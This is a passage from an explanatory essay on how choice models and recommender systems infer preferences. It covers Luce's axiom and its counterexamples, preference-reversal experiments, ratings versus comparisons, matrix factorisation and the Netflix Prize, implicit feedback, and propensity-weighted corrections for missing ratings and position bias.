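The Plackett–Luce model extends the formula to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of choices. Joan picks her favourite from the full set, then her favourite from what is left, and so on. At each step, an option's chance is its weight divided by the total weight of the options still available. For a ranking of K options, in which the option in place k has weight π₍ₖ₎,

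P(ranking) = ∏ₖ π₍ₖ₎ / (π₍ₖ₎ + π₍ₖ₊₁₎ + … + π₍K₎)

The gaps in Joan's example correspond to weights of 28 for A, 7 for B and 3 for C. The chance that she ranks them A, B, C is 28/38 × 7/10, or about 52%. With only two options, the formula reduces to Bradley–Terry.

The model assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what else is on offer. The psychologist Duncan Luce published this assumption in 1959, and it is now called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Joan's odds for A over B are 28 to 7, or 4 to 1, whether or not C is available. *Preferences and How to Learn Them* points out that this lets a program break any ranking into pairs and fit the scores from those. The lecture notes also say that Luce's formula results when each option's value includes an independent random term from a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve. Thurstone used a normal distribution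 instead.

### The red bus and the blue bus

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu published a counterexample to Luce's assumption. A commuter is equally likely to go by car or by blue bus, and then the bus company adds a red bus, identical except for its color.

| | Car | Blue bus | Red bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the red bus | 50% | 50% | |
| After, by Luce's assumption | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| After, if colour doesn't matter | 50% | 25% | 25% |

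*Debreu's choice model* describes the red bus as taking half of the blue bus's share and none of the car's. The odds of car against blue bus therefore rise from 1:1 to 2:1, which Luce's assumption forbids. Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer use a version with two buses and a train. The traveller is indifferent between the options in every pair, but picks the train most often when all three are available. No set of weights can reproduce this behaviour, because even odds in every pair make all three weights equal, so the train would be picked only a third of the time.

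Film catalogues contain many near-duplicates. Suppose Joan is equally likely to pick *Alien* or *Casablanca*, and the service adds the director's cut of *Alien* to her options. She now picks *Casablanca* twice as often as the original *Alien*, because her *Alien* picks are split between the two versions. A program that assumes this ratio doesn't depend on the other films on offer would infer that she has come to like *Casablanca* more.

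Modellers can fix this by letting the noise in similar options be correlated. Thurstone's full law already had a term for this correlation, though his simplest version sets it to zero. If Joan's mood raises or lowers her liking for both versions of *Alien* together, the second version adds little to the chance that she picks one of them.

Suppose Joan can rent a film cheaply in low quality or pay more for high quality. The shop then adds a third version, with the same high quality at an even higher price. She has no reason to choose it, but adding it can make her more likely to choose the cheaper high-quality version. This is called the attraction effect, and correlated noise doesn't explain it. If Joan always took the option with the highest value at that moment, a new option could only take choices away from the old ones, even if those values fluctuated together. Hao and Lewis (2024) studied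 attraction effects in moral decisions and found that choice reversals varied across people and scenarios. Differences in how people ranked the options' attributes explained part of this variation, so a program could not remove the effect by applying the same correction to everybody.

### Cycles in one person's choices

If Joan compares each pair of films once, she may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. This is weak evidence of a cyclic preference, because with the scores in the worked example, a person whose choices fit the Bradley–Terry model perfectly would produce a cycle about 11% of the time. The chance of this cycle is 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.097, or about 5.4%, and the chance of the opposite cycle is the same.

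Repeated choices give a better test of whether preferences are consistent. If A usually beats B and B usually beats C, then A should beat C at least half the time. Economists call this condition weak stochastic transitivity. It allows any amount of noise as long as the majority choices form an order.

Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each in 80 of 100 trials. Each film then has 100 wins and 100 losses. When every pair has met equally often, Bradley–Terry scores depend only on the number of wins, so all three films get the same score and the model predicts 50% for each pair. Reversing the cycle would give the same scores. The program would treat Joan as indifferent, although her choices between any two films are quite predictable.

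A sensible rule can produce such a cycle. Suppose Joan judges films on story, acting and photography, and picks whichever film is better on at least two of the three.

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story | A | B | C |
| Acting | B | C | A |
| Photography | C | A | B |

A beats B on story and photography, B beats C on story and acting, and C beats A on acting and photography. A model with several scores for each film and a rule for comparing them can reproduce this cycle. A simpler way to allow cycles is to estimate a separate probability for every pair, but 100 films have 4,950 pairs, and answers about one pair don't help estimate the others. The program must still decide what to recommend. One method in *Preferences and How to Learn Them* is to choose at random, with probabilities set so that no option would beat the chosen one more than half the time on average. In Joan's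 case, this method would recommend each film a third of the time.

### When choices and prices disagree

All these models assume that a person's answers come from the same underlying values, however the question is asked. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this with pairs of gambles that had nearly equal average payoffs. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2.

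In the first experiment, 173 male students chose between a safe bet and a long shot in each pair of gambles. About an hour later, they imagined owning a ticket for each gamble and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it. But 127 students asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. The opposite reversal, choosing the long shot but asking more for the safe bet, was rare, and 83% of students never made it.

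Two further experiments varied the method. One asked students for the highest price they would pay to play, which reduced the overpricing of long shots. In the other, 14 students played for real money, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and invited them to reconsider. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1972), in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, then repeated the test in a Las Vegas casino, where 44 players, seven of them dealers, completed 53 games with their own money.

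| Participants | Money | Price | Priced the long shot higher after choosing the safe bet | Priced the safe bet higher after choosing the long shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 students | Imaginary | Selling | 83% | 6% |
| 66 students | Imaginary | Buying | 51% | 27% |
| 14 students | Real | Selling | 56% | 11% |
| 44 casino players | Real | Selling | 81% | 10% |

Carelessness should produce both kinds of reversal at similar rates, since people chose each type of bet about half the time. The casino also offered bets that lost money on average. If players had named high prices just to keep gambling, these bets would have weakened the effect. Instead, players who chose the long shot priced the safe bet higher 76% of the time, the opposite of the usual pattern.

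Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust downward too little, while people who choose have no such starting point. The experiment with buying prices supports this. The larger the long shot's prize relative to the safe bet's, the more students priced the long shot higher (a correlation of 0.55), but the size of the prize was unrelated to their choices. The size of the possible losses affected choices but not prices. *Attentional shifts and preference reversals*, a later eye-tracking study, found evidence that attention also plays a part.

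In an interview after the experiment, Lichtenstein asked one student about a pair of bets from which he had chosen the safe bet three times. The student had priced the safe bet at 400 points each time, and the long shot at 500, 650 and 550. He said he was satisfied with his bids and his choices.

The economists Grether and Plott (1979), in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon*, ran experiments "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics", but the reversals persisted. According to *Preference Reversals* (2010), adding incentives in the early replications changed the overall reversal rates little. Grether and Cox (1996), in *The preference reversal phenomenon*, had more success with repeated auctions. By the fifth round, the results differed from those of people who had repeated the pricing task alone. Collins and James (2015) observe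 that the auctions replaced an individual decision with a market. People who rate films don't bid against each other, so the auction result gives little reason to trust ratings.

Another explanation is that some people's preferences really are cyclic. For some sum of money, a person might prefer the long shot to the money, the money to the safe bet, and the safe bet to the long shot. Her prices would then accurately reflect her preferences. Regret theory predicts such cycles for people who give extra weight to large differences between what they get and what they could have had. If she chooses the money over the long shot, she risks missing a big prize, and if she chooses the safe bet over the money, she risks ending up with nothing.

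In *Do Preference Reversals Disappear When We Allow for Probabilistic Choice?*, Loomes and Pogrebna (2015) provide the best evidence against cycles as the main cause of preference reversals. They offered people the same gambles against various sure sums several times, and inferred each gamble's value from the sum at which a person chose each option equally often. With these values, most reversals disappeared and the rest were small. When the same people stated their values directly, the usual pattern of reversals returned strongly. Most people's repeated choices also satisfied weak stochastic transitivity.

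A system that combines choices with stated prices may therefore be fitting one score to two different orderings. Combining choices with star ratings is less of a problem. In earlier work, Lichtenstein and Slovic found that ratings of a gamble's attractiveness, like choices, depended mostly on the probabilities, whereas prices depended mostly on the payoffs.

### Asking for ratings or for rankings

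Yannakakis and Martínez (2015), in *Ratings are overrated!*, argue that researchers who study how people use computers should replace rating questionnaires with rankings. They repeat the objections about personal scales and unequal steps, and add that ratings depend on the order of the questions. For example, people may rate whatever comes last more highly. In two data sets where the same participants gave both ratings and rankings, the ratings were less consistent and more affected by order. They answer the objection that rankings contain less information by arguing that the extra information in ratings comes from treating labels as numbers, which they consider a mistake.

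This reply is too strong, because fine-grained ratings can help predict how people order items. Sengupta, Srebro and Evans (2019), in *Simple Surveys*, compared four kinds of question: thumbs, a five-point scale, a slider and a choice between two items. Participants judged how safe street scenes looked, how appealing paintings were or how funny animal clips were, with 100 items in each set and 46 to 50 people for each kind of question. Each person answered 80 questions of one kind, which the researchers used to predict 20 further comparisons by the same person. Sliders gave the best predictions for all three sets, five-point ratings and comparisons were about equal in second place, and thumbs did worst.

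Sliders may have done so well partly because ratings imply many comparisons. Placing 80 items at different positions on a slider implicitly compares 3,160 pairs. Spreading 80 ratings evenly over five labels leaves 600 of those pairs tied, and using thumbs leaves at least 1,560 tied. Making 80 direct comparisons covers only 80 pairs, plus any that follow by transitivity. Surprisingly, comparisons still did as well as the five-point scale. Sengupta and colleagues suggest that people's use of the scale drifts over time, which wastes much of its detail. Comparisons may also have had an advantage because the test questions were comparisons too.

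Comparisons did worst at predicting the group's overall order. About 50 people answered 80 questions each, which gave fewer answers than the 4,950 possible pairs. The researchers also scored each item by its average share of wins, without adjusting for which items it was compared with. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model makes that adjustment and might have worked better.

Comparisons weren't quicker than stars or thumbs in this experiment. At the start, all three took three to four seconds per question, while the slider took six to eight. Boroomand and Wright cite earlier studies in which comparisons were faster than ratings and about 20% more stable over time. The findings may differ because of the items. Joan can look at a painting on the screen, but she has to remember a film she saw last year, and comparing films means remembering two.

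Ranking a long list is much harder than either. Ten films can be ordered in more than 3.6 million ways, and Boroomand and Wright consider full rankings impractical to collect. They instead choose each comparison by how much its answer is likely to improve the final recommendation. There is no point in asking Joan to compare *Casablanca* and *Titanic* if the service will recommend *Alien* whichever she prefers.

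Sometimes a rating is the only practical choice, because a person who has tried only one version of a program can't compare it with another. Yannakakis and Martínez accept ratings in such studies. When each person has rated several things, they recommend using the ratings only to compare things rated by the same person, as Cohen and colleagues do, and leaving out any pair with equal ratings.

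## Predicting preferences from ratings, clicks and purchases

Joan's ratings and comparisons cover only films she has already judged. To recommend others, a service has to estimate how she would respond to them, usually from other people's records. The developers of Tapestry, the first recommender system, named this technique collaborative filtering.

### Filling a gap in a table

Suppose Joan hasn't seen *Casablanca*, and three other people have.

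| | *Alien* | *Blade Runner* | *Titanic* | *Casablanca* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joan | 5 | 4 | 2 | ? |
| Nadia | 5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Tom | 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Omar | 1 | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Nadia and Tom rate films much as Joan does, and Omar's ratings are nearly the opposite of hers. If people who agreed before will agree again, Joan's rating should be near Nadia's 4 and Tom's 3. The average of those two ratings is 3.5, and including Omar's 5 would raise it to 4.

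A program can also compare columns instead of rows. The other viewers' ratings of *Casablanca* rise and fall with their ratings of *Titanic*, and move in the opposite direction to their ratings of *Alien* and *Blade Runner*. On this evidence, the 2 Joan gave *Titanic* is the best guide to her rating of *Casablanca*. Neither estimate is very reliable with so few viewers. Real systems average over many neighbouring people or films and give the most similar ones the most weight.

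The assumption of continued agreement can fail even with plenty of data, because Joan and Nadia may agree about science fiction but differ about wartime romances. It also can't be used for a member who has rated nothing or a film that nobody has rated. Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) call this the cold start problem in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. Methods that use descriptions of the films, such as genre and cast, do better in these cases.

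### Matrix factorisation

Most pairs of people have rated few of the same films, so their rows are hard to compare directly. Matrix factorisation avoids this problem by giving each person and each film a vector, a short list of numbers, often 20 to 100. Nobody decides in advance what the numbers should stand for. The program searches for values that reproduce the known ratings, then uses them to predict the missing ones.

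The predicted rating of film i by user u is

r̂ᵤᵢ = a + bᵤ + bᵢ + xᵤ · yᵢ

Here a is the average of all ratings, bᵤ is how far this user's ratings tend to lie above or below it, and bᵢ is the same measure for the film's ratings. The last term multiplies the user's vector xᵤ by the film's vector yᵢ, number by number, and adds up the results. This sum estimates how well this film suits this person, which averages can't capture.

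Koren and colleagues give the example of a critical viewer called Joe. The average rating is 3.7, *Titanic* tends to get 0.5 more than that, and Joe tends to give 0.3 less, so the averages alone predict 3.7 + 0.5 − 0.3 = 3.9 stars. Now suppose Joe's vector is (1.0, 0.2) and the film's is (−0.8, 1.0). Their product is

1.0 × (−0.8) + 0.2 × 1.0 = −0.6

and the prediction drops to 3.3. If the first number happened to track science fiction and the second romance, we could say that Joe loves science fiction, mildly likes romance, and would find too little of the former in *Titanic*.

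To find the vectors, the program minimises the squared errors on the known ratings plus a penalty:

Σ [ (rᵤᵢ − r̂ᵤᵢ)² + λ(‖xᵤ‖² + ‖yᵢ‖² + bᵤ² + bᵢ²) ]

The penalty grows with the size of the numbers. Without it, a program choosing 50 numbers for someone who has rated only three films could fit those ratings exactly in countless ways, most of them useless for predicting a fourth. The penalty keeps the person's vector close to zero, and the predictions close to the averages, until there are enough ratings to justify larger values. Engineers choose λ by trying several values and checking the predictions against ratings they have held back.

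A common way to fit the vectors is to start with arbitrary values and go through the ratings one at a time, adjusting the vectors a little after each. Suppose Joe gives *Titanic* 4 stars, so the prediction of 3.3 was 0.7 too low. The program multiplies the error by a small number, then adds that multiple of the film's vector to Joe's and the same multiple of Joe's old vector to the film's. If the small number is 0.1, and ignoring the penalty, Joe's vector becomes (0.944, 0.27) and the film's becomes (−0.73, 1.014). The prediction rises to about 3.5. The update also slightly changes every other viewer's prediction for *Titanic* and Joe's predictions for other films, including those he has never seen.

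### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix, which then mainly sent DVDs by post, published more than 100 million ratings that about 480,000 customers had given to nearly 18,000 films. It offered $1 million to the first team to predict withheld ratings with an error at least 10% lower than its own system's. In a table with a row for each customer and a column for each film, about 99% of the 8.5 billion cells were blank. Matrix factorisation describes the whole table using about 25 million numbers if each customer and each film has a vector of 50 numbers.

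Koren, Bell and Volinsky led for much of the contest, improving on Netflix's system by 8.43% in 2007 and 9.46% in 2008. Their model became much more accurate when the averages and the users' vectors could change over time, partly because different members of a household might be doing the rating. It also became more accurate when it took account of which films a person had rated, regardless of the number of stars. In September 2009 a larger team that included them won with an improvement of 10.06%.

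Netflix adopted parts of the winning entry, although people often call the contest a waste because the company never used the whole entry. FlowingData's *Why $1m Netflix algorithm never went to production* quotes Netflix's explanation that the entry blended hundreds of models and that the extra accuracy "did not seem to justify the engineering effort". According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, the company did take up variants of matrix factorisation and of restricted Boltzmann machines, a kind of neural network. The two methods made different errors, so averaging their predictions worked better than using either alone. *The Netflix Recommender System* (Gomez-Uribe and Hunt, 2015) confirms that algorithms from the contest were still predicting ratings at Netflix six years later.

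By then predicted ratings mattered much less. When Netflix mailed DVDs, a star rating was the main sign that a customer had watched one. Streaming let the company record what each member played, when, on which device and for how long, as well as which recommendations they passed over. Star ratings had also turned out to predict viewing poorly. Ryan reports in *Should retailers ditch five star ratings* that members rated films like critics, judging quality rather than their own enjoyment, and often gave documentaries five stars.

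### Preference and confidence

Viewing records need a different method because they contain no low ratings. A program that fits star ratings can skip the blank cells, since the known ratings include ones and twos. In a table of viewing records, every filled cell is positive, so a program that skipped the blanks could fit the data perfectly by predicting "yes" for everything. The program therefore has to assume something about the films Joan didn't watch.

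Hu, Koren and Volinsky (2008), in *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets*, split each record into two numbers. Let rᵤᵢ be the amount of interaction, so that 0.7 means a user watched 70% of a show and 2 means she watched it twice. The preference pᵤᵢ is 1 if rᵤᵢ is above zero, and 0 otherwise. The confidence is

cᵤᵢ = 1 + αrᵤᵢ

and α = 40 worked well in their experiments. The program then looks for vectors that minimise

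Σ cᵤᵢ(pᵤᵢ − xᵤ · yᵢ)² + λ(Σ‖xᵤ‖² + Σ‖yᵢ‖²)

with the first sum running over every pair of a user and a show, including the blanks. Joan's records might look like this:

| | Amount r | Preference p | Confidence c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy, four episodes | 4 | 1 | 161 |
| Glacier documentary, watched once | 1 | 1 | 41 |
| Crime series, 11 minutes of a 55-minute episode | 0.2 | 1 | 9 |
| *Titanic*, not watched | 0 | 0 | 1 |

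Hu and colleagues treat not watching as weak evidence of no interest, because Joan might not know that a show exists, or might have been watching something else when it was on. They also treat stopping early as weak evidence of liking, so the 1 for the crime series she gave up on gets more confidence than the 0 for *Titanic*. A service can avoid this by requiring a minimum viewing time before it records a 1.

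They treat the amount watched as confidence rather than strength of preference because someone may watch her favourite film once and a series she merely likes every week. In practice, the amount still affects the predicted scores. The vectors can't reproduce every 1 and 0 exactly, and errors on heavily watched shows count the most, so those shows tend to end up with scores nearer 1. Shows similar to the comedy will therefore probably rise in Joan's list.

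Giving every blank the same confidence also makes the calculation feasible, because the program can compute the blanks' combined contribution once and then correct it for the shows each person watched. Hu and colleagues say that a more careful method would treat some blanks differently from others, for instance when the show was on at an unusual hour.

They tested the method on four weeks of records from about 300,000 television set-top boxes, covering some 17,000 programmes. Because a set might stay on while its owner slept, they gave less weight to each successive programme after a change of channel, halving the weight of the third and giving the fifth almost none. They also used a logarithmic formula for confidence, because some boxes had logged hundreds of hours of the same programme. The method ranked all shows for each viewer, and the researchers checked where the shows watched the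 following week appeared in that ranking, leaving out any the viewer had already seen. In the table, 0% is the top of the list, and random ordering would average 50%.

| Method | Average position of watched shows |
|---|---|
| Most popular shows first | 16.46% |
| Vectors fitted to the raw amounts | 13.40% |
| Similar shows | 10.74% |
| Vectors fitted to 1s and 0s, equal confidence | 10.49% |
| Vectors fitted to 1s and 0s, varying confidence | 8.56% |

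All three vector methods used 100 numbers per vector, and doubling that brought the best result to 8.35%. The comparison supports weighting by confidence, but only for predicting what people watch. As Hu and colleagues point out, a recommender is supposed to help people find things they would otherwise have missed, and a test on what they watched anyway can't measure that.

### Bayesian personalised ranking

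In *BPR*, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) object to filling the blanks with zeros. The service needs to rank the films that Joan hasn't watched, but the zeros train the program to score them all alike. A model flexible enough to fit its data perfectly would give each of them 0 and couldn't rank them. Such methods are usable only because the penalty prevents a perfect fit.

Their alternative, Bayesian personalised ranking, learns from pairs of items. If Joan has watched the comedy and the glacier documentary but not *Alien* or *Titanic*, the program assumes that she prefers each of the two she watched to each of the two she didn't, which gives four pairs. It assumes nothing about how she ranks the comedy against the documentary, or *Alien* against *Titanic*.

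The Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that a user prefers one item to another, but here each user has their own score for each item. Each score can be the product of two vectors, as before. The program maximises the sum of the logarithms of these probabilities, minus a penalty. Someone who has watched 50 films in a catalogue of 5,000 generates 247,500 pairs, so the program draws pairs at random instead of going through them all.

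The assumption about unwatched films is stronger than Hu and colleagues' in one way, because it ranks any film Joan has watched above any film she hasn't, including one she has never heard of. It is weaker in another way, because no pair compares *Alien* with *Titanic*, neither of which she has watched, so other people's records can determine their order. If Joan watches *Alien* tomorrow, the two pairs that ranked it lower disappear, and new pairs rank it above the films she still hasn't watched.

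Rendle and colleagues tested the method on 426,612 purchases from an online shop and on a sample of the Netflix data with the stars removed. They withheld one item per user and measured how often the program ranked it above items the user had never bought or rated. Their method did better than confidence-weighted factorisation on both data sets. On the Netflix sample, it did as well with vectors of 8 numbers as the other method did with 128.

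The test somewhat favours their method because it scores nearly the same thing the method maximises and makes the same assumption about unused items. Also, because the star ratings were removed, the program was predicting which films people would rate, not which they would like. Joan's two-star rating of *Titanic* would count as preferring it to every film she hasn't rated.

### Reading the order of clicks

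Both methods discard the order of people's actions. In *IncVNM*, Wei and Liu (2026) use that order to rank the items on a page. They assume that a user clicks first on the item that interests her most, returns to the list, clicks on the next best, and stops when nothing left is interesting enough. The items she clicked are therefore ranked in the order she clicked them, above all the items she didn't click. If Joan clicks on the third of five items and then the first, the third ranks above the first, and the first ranks above the other three.

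The method counts a missing click against a product only if the product was on the page, which is more cautious than Bayesian personalised ranking. A page without any clicks adds no information about preferences. The method still assumes that Joan looked at all five titles and that their position didn't influence her, but people tend to click near the top of a list.

Wei and Liu designed the method for products with uncertain outcomes, such as shares and insurance. It learns a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which represents choices between gambles, rather than a score for each product. After each page, the program looks for a function that fits the new comparisons and differs as little as possible from the previous one. If clicks contradict each other, the function can violate some comparisons, subject to a penalty. Because the function applies to outcomes, here monthly returns,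 it can rank a share that nobody has clicked on.

The researchers tested the program with a simulated investor who dislikes risk. Over 580 rounds, they showed the investor pages of eight shares chosen from 463 in the S&P 500 index. The investor clicked on shares whose expected utility was above the median. In some runs, the researchers corrupted up to half of the click sequences, for example by swapping two clicks. Without errors, the eight shares that the program ranked highest were a combined 7 places away from their correct positions on average. A standard rule that weighs average return against variance, and does not use clicks, was about 117 places off. With errors in half the sequences, the program's total averaged 18.

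The lists the program displayed were worse than the rankings it had learned, because it picks products partly at random to gather more information. With half the sequences corrupted, these lists were 125 places off, slightly worse than the simple rule, although Wei and Liu describe their method as the best at every error rate. A bigger limitation is that the simulated investor was designed to click in order of preference, apart from the added errors. The experiment shows that the program can recover preferences from click order if people click this way, but it does not test whether they do.

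### What large recommenders predict now

Large services now mostly predict what users will do. *An Industrial-Scale Sequential Recommender for LinkedIn Feed Ranking* (Hertel, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that ranks posts for LinkedIn's 1.2 billion members. The system takes as input up to 1,000 posts that LinkedIn has shown a member and what the member did after seeing each one. A transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, estimates the chance that the member will like a new post, comment on it, share it or linger on it beyond a set time. The system multiplies each chance by a weight, adds the results and ranks posts by the total.

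The weights can change the order of posts even when the predictions about a member stay the same. Suppose a member has a 30% chance of lingering on post A and a 2% chance of responding to it, while the chances for post B are 20% and 5%. If a response counts twice as much as lingering, A ranks first, by 0.34 to 0.30. If it counts five times as much, B ranks first, by 0.45 to 0.40.

In live tests, the new system raised time spent by 2.10% and likes, comments and reshares by 3.52%. With the history of actions, the system no longer needed about 80% of the earlier model's hand-built inputs, but it still needed data on each post's general popularity. Profile information improved predictions most for members with fewer than ten recorded actions, which partly addresses the cold start problem.

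X's feed also ranks posts by the predicted chance that a user will engage with them, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Some newer systems predict the next event in a person's history, much as a language model predicts the next word. *Accelerating Generative Recommendation via Simple Categorical User Sequence Compression* (2026) defines the task as estimating P(next item, next action | history so far), where an action might be a click, a purchase or a dislike. *TGR* (2026) presents a system that can generate a whole ordered list at once. Its targets include watch time, time in the app, completion and satisfaction.

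Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for recommender systems*, report that neural networks at Netflix at first did no better than well-tuned simpler methods. The networks did better once engineers added other kinds of information to the records of who watched what. Even then, large gains on past data didn't always carry over to tests with Netflix members.

### What the vectors describe

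A person's vector can be read only partly as a description of her tastes. When Koren and colleagues plotted the two most important factors in the Netflix data, one ran from crude comedies and horror films to serious dramas with strong female leads, and the other from formulaic blockbusters to quirky independent films. But they also say that some factors can be "completely uninterpretable".

Even the readable ones depend on a choice of axes. Joe's vector was (1.0, 0.2) and that of *Titanic* was (−0.8, 1.0). Replace Joe's two numbers with their sum and their difference, (1.2, 0.8), and the film's with half its sum and half its difference, (0.1, −0.9). The product is

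1.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × (−0.9) = −0.6

as before. If we do the same for every user and every film, no prediction changes. Yet the first factor used to count against *Titanic* for Joe, and now it counts slightly in the film's favour. The penalty doesn't settle the matter, because dividing all the sums and differences by √2 instead keeps every vector at its original length. An analyst can fix the axes by convention, for example by putting the direction with the most variation first, but the ratings don't show that Joe thinks about films along those lines.

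To explain individual recommendations without naming factors, Hu and colleagues rewrite a predicted preference as a sum of contributions from the shows a person has watched. When the program recommended *So You Think You Can Dance* to one viewer, *Hell's Kitchen*, *Judge Judy* and three other shows together contributed 36% of the score. The sum explains how the program calculated the score, but not why the viewer watched those shows.

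Different reasons can produce the same record. Suppose Joan's account plays a crime drama every Thursday. Joan may love crime dramas, she may watch them to keep her flatmate company, or the flatmate may be watching alone. Hu and colleagues found that their predictions were hardly better for the heaviest viewers than for others, and suspected that several people were sharing those televisions. A vector fitted to such an account can predict what will play on Thursday without matching anyone's taste. The viewing record fits all three explanations equally well, and can help distinguish them only if circumstances change, for instance if the flatmate moves out.

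## How what users are shown distorts their ratings and clicks

Joan can only rate or click on things she comes across, and a service chooses many of them. She rates only some of the films she sees, and she tends to click near the top of a list. Her rating may move toward a predicted score if the service displays one. Her tastes may also change after months of recommendations. These effects need different corrections because selection and position affect which responses the service records, a displayed score changes the response itself, and a change of taste alters the underlying preference.

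### Ratings that are missing for a reason

If 50 of the 100 people who know a film would give it five stars and the other 50 would give it two, its true average is 3.5. But if those who like it rate it with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1, the service can expect 20 fives and 5 twos, which average 4.4. Statisticians call such ratings missing not at random, because the chance that a rating is missing depends on what it would have been. More data doesn't help, since the average would still be about 4.4 with a million people.

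The chance that the service observes a given rating is called its propensity. Inverse propensity weighting divides each rating by its propensity, so each five stands for 2.5 people and each two stands for 10:

(20 × 5/0.4 + 5 × 2/0.1) / 100 = (250 + 100) / 100 = 3.5

*Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) applied this method to matrix factorisation by dividing the error on each known rating by that rating's propensity and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

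They also used the weights to compare predictors. In one test, they filled in a complete table of film ratings and then revealed about 5% of it, mostly high ratings. One predictor was perfect except that it turned some one-star ratings into fives. Another turned the same number of four-star ratings into fives, a much smaller mistake. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars, but on the revealed ratings the errors appeared to be 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictor looked far better. The weighted estimates matched the true errors to three decimal places.

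Schnabel and colleagues knew the propensities in that test because they had set them. A service whose users decide what to rate has to estimate them, and the ratings alone may not contain enough information. In the example above, the service has 20 fives, 5 twos and 75 blanks. The expected counts would be the same if 80 people would have given the film five stars, 20 would have given it two, and everyone rated with probability 0.25. The true average would then be 4.4, the same as the observed average, and no correction would be needed. *Weighting-Based Identification and Estimation in Graphical Models of Missing Data* (2026) traces the general difficulty to cases where the propensity depends on values that are missing.

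Wrong propensities give wrong averages. If the service estimates that people who dislike the film rate it with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, the weighted average drops to 3.0. The weights now add up to 75 people instead of 100, and dividing by 75 gives 4.0, which is also wrong. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) notes that the method is unbiased when the propensities of all pairs of users and items are accurate.

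Very small propensities make the estimate unreliable even when they are accurate. Suppose people who dislike the film rate it with probability 0.01, so each of their ratings counts as 100 people. There is a 60% chance that none of the 50 rates it. In that case, with 20 fives, the estimate is 2.5. One rating from this group raises it to 4.5, and two raise it to 6.5, which is above the scale's maximum of 5. The estimates average 3.5 over many repetitions, but the service gets only one of them. Weighting can't help if the propensity is zero, because there are no ratings to weight.

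Engineers often clip propensities, treating every one below some minimum as equal to that minimum. This makes the estimates steadier but adds some bias. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) instead pulls each estimated propensity toward a value for the whole collection. *PUID* (2026) describes another approach, doubly robust estimation, in which the program predicts its own errors for the missing ratings and uses the weighted ratings to correct those predictions. The result is unbiased if either the predicted errors or the propensities are right, but both may be wrong. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still calls setting appropriate propensities a major challenge.

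### Songs that people chose and songs they didn't

Researchers can learn what the missing ratings look like by asking people to rate items picked at random. In August and September 2006, users of Yahoo's LaunchCast internet radio rated ten songs drawn at random from a set of 1,000. *Collaborative Filtering and the Missing at Random Assumption* (Marlin, Zemel and colleagues, 2012) compares the answers of 5,400 of these people with the ratings they had entered in ordinary use. Four- and five-star ratings were many times rarer for the random songs. In about 1,700 cases, a listener had rated the same song in both the survey and ordinary use. These ratings agreed well, so the survey setting doesn't explain the difference.

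From 400 of the participants, Marlin and colleagues estimated how likely a rating was to be in Yahoo's database, given what the listener thought of the song:

| Listener's opinion of the song | Chance that the database held the rating |
|---|---|
| 1 star | 1.4% |
| 2 stars | 1.1% |
| 3 stars | 2.7% |
| 4 stars | 6.3% |
| 5 stars | 22.5% |

These chances combine two kinds of selection, because the radio chose which songs to play and listeners then chose which of those to respond to in the player. In the survey, 94% said they rated songs they loved "very often", compared with 78% for songs they hated and 37% for songs they felt neutral about. If people are that willing to rate songs they hate, the 1.4% is probably so low mostly because LaunchCast used their earlier ratings to choose music and seldom played them such songs. In *Towards Reliable Recommender Systems for Rating Data*, Archimbaud,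 Alfons and Wilms (2024) examined 2,361 listeners who had rated at least 20 songs of their own choice. The listeners most often gave those songs one star, and next most often five. For random songs, ratings became less common with each additional star.

When Marlin and colleagues built the chances in the table into a prediction model, its average error on random songs fell from 1.21 stars to 0.71. But they needed random ratings to estimate those chances. When the model had to adjust the chances itself while learning people's tastes, it did much worse and tended to treat nearly all the missing ratings as twos. As in the film example, several combinations of tastes and propensities could account for the same records.

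Schnabel and colleagues used 5% of the random Yahoo ratings to estimate propensities, and weighting then cut the average error from 1.15 stars to 0.81. They also had 290 people shop for a coat in a simulated online store, then rate 24 coats they had looked at and 16 random ones. Here they estimated propensities from facts about the shoppers and coats, such as age group and colour, instead of from random ratings, and the error fell only from 0.92 to 0.86. The two data sets differ in too many ways to attribute the whole difference to the random ratings, but the results are consistent with such ratings being useful.

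*KuaiRand* (2022) presents a data set from the Chinese video app Kuaishou that includes responses to randomly selected videos, and it describes random exposure as the fundamental solution to this distortion. But random exposure makes people watch or listen to things they mostly don't want. LaunchCast listeners, for example, gave very few of the random songs a high rating.

### Clicks and position

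A click has a propensity too, because Joan can't click on a title she never looked at. The position-based model, which Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, test on search data, assumes that a click requires both examination and attraction:

P(click) = P(user examines the position) × P(item attracts a user who examines it)

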